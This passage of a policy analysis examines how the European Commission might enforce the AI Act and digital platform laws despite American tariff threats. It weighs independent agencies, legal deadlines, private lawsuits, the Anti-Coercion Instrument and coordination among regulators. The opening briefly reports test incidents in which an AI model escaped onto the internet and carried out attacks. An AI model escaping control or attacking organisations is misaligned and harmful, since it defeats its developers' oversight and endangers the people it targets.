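The Commission may also lack jurisdiction over the incidents that prompted its questions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

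The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody had planned these attacks, so they do not fit that definition, even though the AI model was loose on the internet.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A developer that already sells a powerful model has a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and a test in which the model escapes is evidence of how well the developer has done so. One of OpenAI's two models was Sol, its flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe in July, the exclusion for work before release would hardly cover it. The companies have a much stronger case for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use.

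This gives the Commission a reason for caution unrelated to American pressure. If it fined OpenAI and the EU courts then ruled that testing is exempt, every developer would know that the Commission can't regulate the stage at which these accidents occur. A case about late or misleading incident reports would be less ambitious but safer.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), might fill part of the gap. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, which has a higher maximum fine and allows daily penalties. But Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, notes that the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, about the gap. Benifei wants new rules on liability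 for harm caused by AI, since the Commission withdrew its earlier proposal.

### A first step or a substitute for action?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

In November three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The group asked the EU to follow up its information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough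 capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results.

The Commission answers such criticism by saying that enforcement is already under way. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just "a set of rules on paper". Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and was ready to take all necessary steps. Her statement is more accurate, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, and the Commission has not yet issued any orders or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

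But a determined regulator would probably also have spent just over three months asking questions. The law requires the Commission to ask for information before it evaluates a model for compliance, and under the DSA it sent X five requests before reaching preliminary findings. If a firm regulator had a 90% chance of still only asking questions at this stage, and a yielding one had a 95% chance, a company that was initially 60% confident that the Commission was firm should now be 59% confident.

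The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it might cause. This is some evidence of hesitation about new rules, but the Commission could be reluctant to add rules and still enforce the ones it has.

The next two months should be more informative, partly because the Bloomberg report gave OpenAI and Anthropic a date by which to expect an investigation. If January passes without one, and the Commission gives no legal or technical reason, the companies will probably conclude that somebody stopped it, much as observers did when the Commission put off Google's advertising fine in September 2025. Opening a case would be only modest evidence of resolve, since the Commission opened its case on X's handling of illegal content in December 2023 and still hasn't finished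 it.

### Speed, and Europe's need for the models

A slow case against a platform leaves a bad practice in place for longer, but people can usually undo much of the damage. Apple, for example, can let developers advertise lower prices just as easily after it loses a case. An AI model that breaks into a hospital or a power company may do its harm in a day. The Commission's first cases under the DMA took 13 to 28 months. If a case against an AI developer took that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before it ended.

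Market restrictions are quicker than fines, but they can help prevent this kind of accident only indirectly, by making a company fear for its European sales. The Commission can order the company to stop offering a model in the EU. It cannot easily stop a test in a California data centre, and the model can attack a European company from there even if it isn't sold in the EU.

Such an order would also harm Europe. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and over 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models, according to figures Nagrath (2026) collects for ITIF in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. European companies have built these models into their own products, and Cornelißen advises project managers to treat losing access to a model in the EU as a separate risk.

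The simple model of enforcement left out this cost. In the earlier example, enforcement was worthwhile as long as it raised the risk of retaliation by less than 0.25. If withdrawing an AI model also cost European users €4 billion, the benefit of enforcement would fall from €5 billion to €1 billion, and the threshold would fall to 0.05. Almost any tariff threat would then stop the Commission.

Developers can make the same calculation, so they have good reason to doubt that the Commission would recall a leading model over anything short of a disaster. Fines and binding commitments are more believable because European users keep the product. A narrower restriction might also be believable, such as disabling a model's ability to act on its own while leaving the chatbot available.

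### When Washington restrains its own developers

The American government has defended Google and X against European regulators, but it has also taken American models off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under the order, the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

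Washington did within days what the Commission has so far only mentioned at a press briefing. Washington's task was much easier because the companies are on its territory, no foreign government could threaten it with tariffs on their behalf, and it did not have to publish preliminary findings.

This weakens one American objection to the AI Act. The administration can hardly argue that nobody should hold back a powerful model for safety reasons when it has done so itself. It can still argue that only Washington should decide, and it may care more about that than about the size of any fine. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code. American officials who treat the most advanced models as a matter of national security may object to such a demand more strongly than they did to a search for X's advertisements.

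American views on AI rules are also less settled than those on the DMA. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and Virkkunen acknowledges that Washington opposes international regulation. But in September two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, proposed a federal AI Safety Board, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). That comes to about $91 million for a year-long violation. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October, but the Democrats have since won both chambers, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres.

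From January, a Democratic majority will also control the House Judiciary Committee, whose Republicans subpoenaed platforms over the DSA and published officials' names. This removes one of the pressures on the Commission's staff, but the president keeps his powers over tariffs and visas. Washington does not appear to have retaliated over the AI Office's requests so far, though the Commission has not yet imposed a fine.

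### The complaint that the Act burdens American firms

ITIF's first argument against the AI Act, made by Nagrath, is that American companies will bear most of the costs of complying. Seven of the twelve developers that have probably crossed the computing threshold are American, and only one is European. Nagrath argues that Chinese rivals, which have 0.03% of Europe's chatbot traffic, can spend the money they save on research and on winning customers elsewhere.

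Nagrath also objects to fines based on worldwide turnover. She cites the Act's highest maximum, 7%, but that applies to banned practices. The limit for general-purpose models is 3%. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. Even the 3% limit would allow a fine of about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue.

The point about turnover is fair for a company like Microsoft, but it has little force for OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies the Commission is questioning, because they sell hardly anything except AI. The argument about China is weaker. A Chinese developer that offers a powerful model in Europe has the same duties, and it has less to lose mainly because it has fewer European customers. The threshold is also harder to call discriminatory than the DMA's, because it depends on the computing power used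 to train a model and applies to companies of any size or nationality, including European ones.

ITIF's remedy is also milder here. Nagrath asks Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington, whereas ITIF has urged a Section 301 petition against the DMA if talks fail.

No AI developer appears to have publicly asked for tariffs or a Section 301 case over the AI Act, but two have come fairly close to asking for some kind of help. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would raise discriminatory treatment in Europe with the American government, though he was speaking about EU rules in general. A month later, in a passage on copyright, OpenAI urged the White House to keep less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies.

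Developers have had little reason to go further because nobody has fined them, and some have made it awkward for themselves to do so. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A company that has publicly warned about losing control of its models would find it hard to describe questions about that risk as protectionism. Its shareholders might be less reluctant to do so after a large fine. Coupang's investors filed their petition in their own names, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November.

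## Rules that limit a regulator's freedom to give way

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot predict whether the Commission will open cases against them, because the Commission is free not to. If it doesn't, it need not say whether the reason was the law, the evidence or a tariff. In Schelling's example, a house buyer gained by giving up the freedom to concede. Reformers have proposed several ways for a regulator to do the same, and private claimants already limit what a regulator can concede.

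### An independent enforcer

The most direct reform is to give the decision to an agency with no responsibility for trade. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) considers this for the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act, but recommends it only for the DSA.

Its model is the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024 to supervise 40 large financial groups. The Commission would still decide which platforms count as very large and make the final decision on broad principles. The new agency would inspect platforms, decide whether they had broken the law, and impose fines and remedies. At AMLA, a chair and five full-time members make decisions of this kind. The Commission proposes candidates for the chair, the European Parliament examines them, and the Council, which represents the national governments, appoints one. The Council can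 remove the chair only for serious misconduct or if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job.

Bruegel estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 people for the 21 platforms and search engines designated at the time. That is about ten for each, compared with three evaluators per developer at the AI Office. The largest platforms already pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income under the DSA, so the agency could have an income that politicians don't have to renew. Gatekeepers pay no such fee under the DMA.

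Bruegel leaves out the DMA because the officials who enforce it rely on the Commission's competition department, and two separate enforcers might punish a company twice for the same conduct. It also leaves out the AI Act because the rules are still changing and the Commission needs its own experts to draft the changes.

Küsters reaches the opposite conclusion on the DMA and proposes a European Digital Markets Authority with a fixed term and a protected budget, as independent as the European Central Bank. But an agency created by ordinary law would be less protected than the bank, because legislators could weaken it with another ordinary law. The EU treaties guarantee the bank's independence, and changing them requires every member state to agree.

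EU case law also limits what an agency can do. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could delegate only clearly defined powers to outside bodies, not broad policy discretion. It relaxed this rule in 2014, when Britain challenged the power of the EU's securities regulator to restrict short selling. An agency may now use some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and judges can review its decisions. Checking whether X has a searchable advertising archive would easily meet that test. Judging whether X has done enough about risks to public debate might not, and the agency would most need protection from Washington in such cases. Bruegel answers that the Commission's guidelines and audit rules are steadily narrowing the discretion.

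Indirect evidence suggests that independence improves enforcement. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that formally independent authorities had a better reputation for quality. Two other studies found that formal independence has no effect if the government keeps control in practice. None of this research examined how regulators respond to a foreign tariff threat. Governments also keep some influence over independent regulators through appointments. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent body, with a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth.

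Bruegel also models the dispute as a simple game. The EU gains from enforcement but loses more if a trade war follows. If Washington credibly commits to retaliating, the EU gives way. If an agency makes the decision and the EU can't give way, a tariff only adds to Washington's own losses, and Bruegel expects Washington to stop imposing it. But if both sides are committed, the immediate result is a trade war. Brazil's government, for example, could not stop its Supreme Court from acting, and Washington imposed a 50% tariff.

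In the simple model of enforcement, using the earlier figures, enforcement brings €5 billion in benefits and retaliation would cost €20 billion. An agency that ignores trade would enforce even if this raised the probability of retaliation by 30 percentage points, for an expected loss of €6 billion. Independence would then make the regulator more credible but leave the country with an expected net loss of €1 billion. The country benefits only if Washington sees that threats don't work and makes fewer of them.

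The main objection is that independence removes political backing along with political interference. A commissioner who signs a fine has the support of the other commissioners and the EU's trade powers. An agency chair facing an American entry ban would have neither, and national governments could tell Washington that they disagreed with the fine but couldn't stop it. Bruegel lists this ability to deflect blame as an advantage, but the benefit would go to the governments. A separate enforcer also wouldn't prevent political concessions made while rules are being written, including two of Bruegel's own examples of the Commission yielding. The Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy in 2021, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certificate for cloud services after American threats.

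An independent agency would find public confrontation easier and could still settle cases quietly, as Ireland's agency does. It might even be able to stay silent for longer, because firms would have less reason to take a delay for fear. But it could not easily hold back a decision for a month to protect carmakers, so Europe would lose any ambiguity that depends on coordinating fines with trade talks.

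### A legal duty to act

Under another approach, the Commission keeps the decision, but the courts stop it from deciding on the wrong grounds. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union already requires the Commission to be "completely independent". EU judges let it choose which cases to pursue first, provided it applies objective criteria and gives reasons. Küsters argues that fear of a tariff is not a legitimate reason, because it is unrelated to the DMA's purposes.

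A court can annul a Commission decision for misuse of powers if the Commission took it exclusively or predominantly for a purpose other than the one the law intended. It is hard to prove that an improper purpose was predominant, because the Commission can nearly always name an ordinary reason as well. The remedy also applies only to decisions the Commission has actually taken, so it might work against a decision to close a case or accept a weak promise, but not when the Commission prepares a fine and never issues it.

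Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides a separate remedy for delay, the action for failure to act. The claimant first calls on the institution to act. If the institution hasn't stated its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. This remedy works well when the law sets a firm deadline. Sweden won such a case in 2015 because the Commission had missed a legal deadline for setting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The court rejected the Commission's excuse that it was still assessing the economic impact.

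The DMA gives claimants much weaker legal rights. Its twelve-month period for deciding a case is only a target. It also gives competitors no right of complaint and no right to a reasoned decision, which competition law gives complainants. The publishers who complained about Google's advertising business therefore had a stronger legal position than a hotel site complaining about Google's search results. Küsters thinks the DMA may still offer a better legal basis than competition law because it says that the Commission "shall" take the necessary actions to monitor compliance. That is optimistic, since the Commission can monitor a company for years without fining it.

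Member states and the European Parliament can sue the Commission more easily than companies can. Parliament did so in 2021, when the Commission was slow to use a new law that lets the EU withhold money from governments that undermine the rule of law. Parliament dropped the case after the Commission began proceedings against Hungary. In November 2025 the Socialist group in Parliament reportedly asked for a formal inquiry, a step well short of a lawsuit, into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the DSA.

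Even a claimant with the right to sue would struggle to prove the Commission's motive. The reported reason for delaying Google's advertising fine in September 2025 still rests on unnamed sources. The EU's rules on public access to documents let the Commission withhold papers to protect investigations and international relations, and a memo linking a fine to a car tariff would concern both.

If the regulator had a strict deadline, a court would only have to check whether it had been met, without asking why the regulator delayed. A delay would also do much more damage to the regulator's credibility. In the earlier example, one delay cut a company's confidence that the regulator was firm from 60% to a third. If a deadline reduced a firm regulator's late decisions from 30% to 5% and left a yielding regulator's at 90%, one delay would cut that confidence to about 8%.

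A regulator with such a deadline can make almost no use of strategic ambiguity. Private talks become harder because a company can use up the time, though a warning has more force if the regulator can say that it must soon decide. Public confrontation becomes easier, since officials can tell Washington that they had no choice. The main objection is that judges can more easily force a regulator to decide than to impose a meaningful penalty. Under the DMA, the Commission "may" impose a fine when it finds a breach, so a frightened regulator could meet every deadline and still impose only a token fine or none.

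### Lawsuits that no official can withdraw

A competitor or customer who loses money because of a breach can sue for damages, and no trade commissioner can postpone the judgment. Courts awarded large sums in late 2025.

| Court | Company | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Competition Appeal Tribunal, London, October 2025 | Apple | App Store commissions were excessive; damages of up to £1.5bn for British users |
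| Berlin Regional Court, November 2025 | Google | €465m to the price-comparison site Idealo and €107m to a smaller rival, including interest |
| Commercial court in Madrid, November 2025 | Meta | €479m to 87 Spanish media companies, for using personal data unlawfully to win advertising |

All three companies said they would appeal, so they may end up paying less. But Idealo's award alone was slightly larger than the Commission's July 2026 fine on Google over its search engine, and the court in Madrid ordered Meta to pay more than twice its DMA fine. The Spanish judge did not have to wait for Ireland's data protection authority. The media companies sued over unfair competition, and the Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that national law may let competitors base such claims on GDPR breaches.

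Damages can make up for a weakness in the Commission's fines, which are capped at a percentage of turnover, because damages have no such cap. In the earlier example of a €300 million gain and a €1 billion fine, the company complied only if p was at least 0.3. If a finding of breach would also lead to €500 million in damages, the company complies if p is at least 0.2.

Injunctions, which order a company to change its conduct, can be much faster than damages. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court gave Meta two weeks to offer Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple and lasting way to choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued under the DSA before a national election. The penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, is tiny for Meta, but the court set it without any decision from Brussels. National courts can apply the DMA too. In August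 2025 a court in Mainz ruled against Google in a case over its favouring of Gmail on Android phones, brought by the company behind the German email services GMX and Web.de.

Private lawsuits depend partly on the regulator. Idealo could rely on the Commission's 2017 decision that Google had favoured its own shopping service, because national courts may not contradict such a decision. Without such a decision, a claimant has to prove the breach from documents that the company holds. A regulator that gives way therefore makes later claims harder to win. Even with the decision, Idealo waited eight years for its award and got about a seventh of the €3.3 billion it had asked for.

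They also work best when the victims are easy to identify. A price-comparison site can show how much traffic it lost, but it is much harder to say who could claim damages when an AI developer tests a model carelessly.

No American tariff is known to have followed these judgments. But Idealo's majority owner is Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, and the US government could object under the February 2025 memorandum if such awards to domestic firms became common.

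Private claims strengthen the case for public confrontation, because victims can use a published finding in court. Under quiet enforcement, a company may offer the regulator more to avoid a finding that would lead to many lawsuits, but the regulator can't promise that the matter will end there, and the victims lose their best evidence. Strategic ambiguity is the worst approach for claimants, because they may wait years to learn whether there will be a finding.

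### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

Europe could also threaten countermeasures against a state that retaliates. The European Union adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, after China blocked trade with Lithuania over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The regulation defines economic coercion as applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act.

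Trump's July 2026 post comes close to that definition. As Superville and Binkley reported, he wrote that the penalties on American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a tariff in the same message. The November tariffs are a harder case because they officially concern excess manufacturing capacity. American entry bans on officials probably fall outside the definition, since they don't affect trade or investment.

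| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the measure or threat | Commission | 4 months |
| Determine that it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Hold talks and assess whether countermeasures are needed | Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, after a vote in a committee of member states | None |
| Apply them | | Within 3 months of adoption |

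These limits add up to more than 15 months, although the EU can move faster at every stage. A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto.

According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, besides imposing tariffs, the EU could restrict services and investment, suspend intellectual property rights, or exclude companies from public contracts. These countermeasures would hurt the United States more than tariffs would, because it sells Europe more services than it buys. They must not exceed the injury to the EU. If the coercion is a threat, they take effect only once the other country carries it out, so until then the EU can only threaten in return. This is a serious limitation, because most successful pressure in Drezner's data never went beyond a threat.

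The EU seriously considered using the instrument in 2025, after Trump's April tariffs, but signed a trade deal instead. It seriously considered using it again in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. He withdrew the threat, and European leaders reportedly told the Commission to speed up its preparations. The EU does not appear to have used the instrument since. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the obstacle to using it is political, not technical.

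Schaupp's paper for the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, explains part of that obstacle. It counts 27 episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. In each, at most seven states were directly targeted or particularly exposed, so they needed at least eight others to vote with them and accept a risk on their behalf. This is a good explanation of why a threat to French wine might go unanswered, but a weaker one for inaction over a tariff on the whole EU, which would hit every member state, though not equally.

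GTPO proposes letting the Commission determine whether coercion has taken place, while member states keep control over the response. Published indicators would trigger a mandatory examination by the Commission. This would remove the member states' vote on whether coercion has occurred, but the decision would go to the same institution that reportedly held back a fine to protect a car tariff. The paper's recommendation of fund-like "solidarity" for the hardest-hit countries and industries may be more promising. The Commission planned to present a solidarity mechanism in December 2026. If it reduces the losses of wine producers, for example, they will have less reason to lobby for leniency.

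The main objection to a counter-threat is escalation. Suppose a fine raises the risk of American retaliation by 0.3, for an expected loss of €6 billion. If the counter-threat halves that added risk, the expected loss falls to €3 billion, so the fine's €5 billion benefit outweighs it. But if any retaliation then leads to a longer trade war that costs €40 billion, the expected loss is €6 billion again. The counter-threat has to reduce the risk by a larger factor than it increases the damage, and nobody has tested whether it would. Europe is also poorly placed to escalate against the companies it regulates, because many European businesses depend on American cloud services and AI models.

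The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument helps a regulator confront a company publicly by offering it support after a fine. It makes quiet enforcement harder, since a formal finding of coercion turns a company's case into a dispute between governments. The EU can still be vague about which countermeasures it would choose, which may unsettle American companies more than a published list would. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf prefers a clearly defined framework aimed at the other country's economic weaknesses, because he thinks it would deter better. Either approach would fail if other governments doubted that 15 member states would ever vote for it.

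### Acting with other countries

Wolf also wants the EU to coordinate countermeasures with close trading partners. The Anti-Coercion Instrument already requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with other countries that face similar coercion, including on a joint response. Regulators could coordinate earlier, by investigating a company together and announcing their findings on the same day. If the company's home government wanted to retaliate, it would then have to target several countries, at greater cost to its own importers, or justify singling one out.

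Privacy regulators have shown that joint investigations can work. Canada's privacy commissioner and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office jointly investigated the American genetic testing company 23andMe after a data breach affecting almost seven million people. They published joint findings in June 2025, and Britain fined the company £2.31 million. Canada's commissioner had no power to fine, so the partnership gave its findings more force. But 23andMe had already filed for bankruptcy and had little political influence, so the case is almost no guide to how the US government would react if several regulators fined Google together.

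The disputes over digital services taxes are a better guide to retaliation, although the governments involved did not act together. The United States suspended its 2021 tariffs on six of them, while Canada gave way when it stood alone in 2025. But the suspension probably had more to do with the talks on a global tax agreement than with the number of countries. Being one of many targets also protects a country less than it once did, since the United States put tariffs on dozens of economies at once in July 2026.

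A coalition of regulators is vulnerable to separate deals. If Washington offers one member a lower tariff for leaving, the others face more of the risk, and they know this before joining. A joint public finding makes leaving more embarrassing, so joint action is best suited to confrontation. Regulators with different deadlines and disclosure laws find it hard to maintain strategic ambiguity together, because any one of them can reveal the group's plans.
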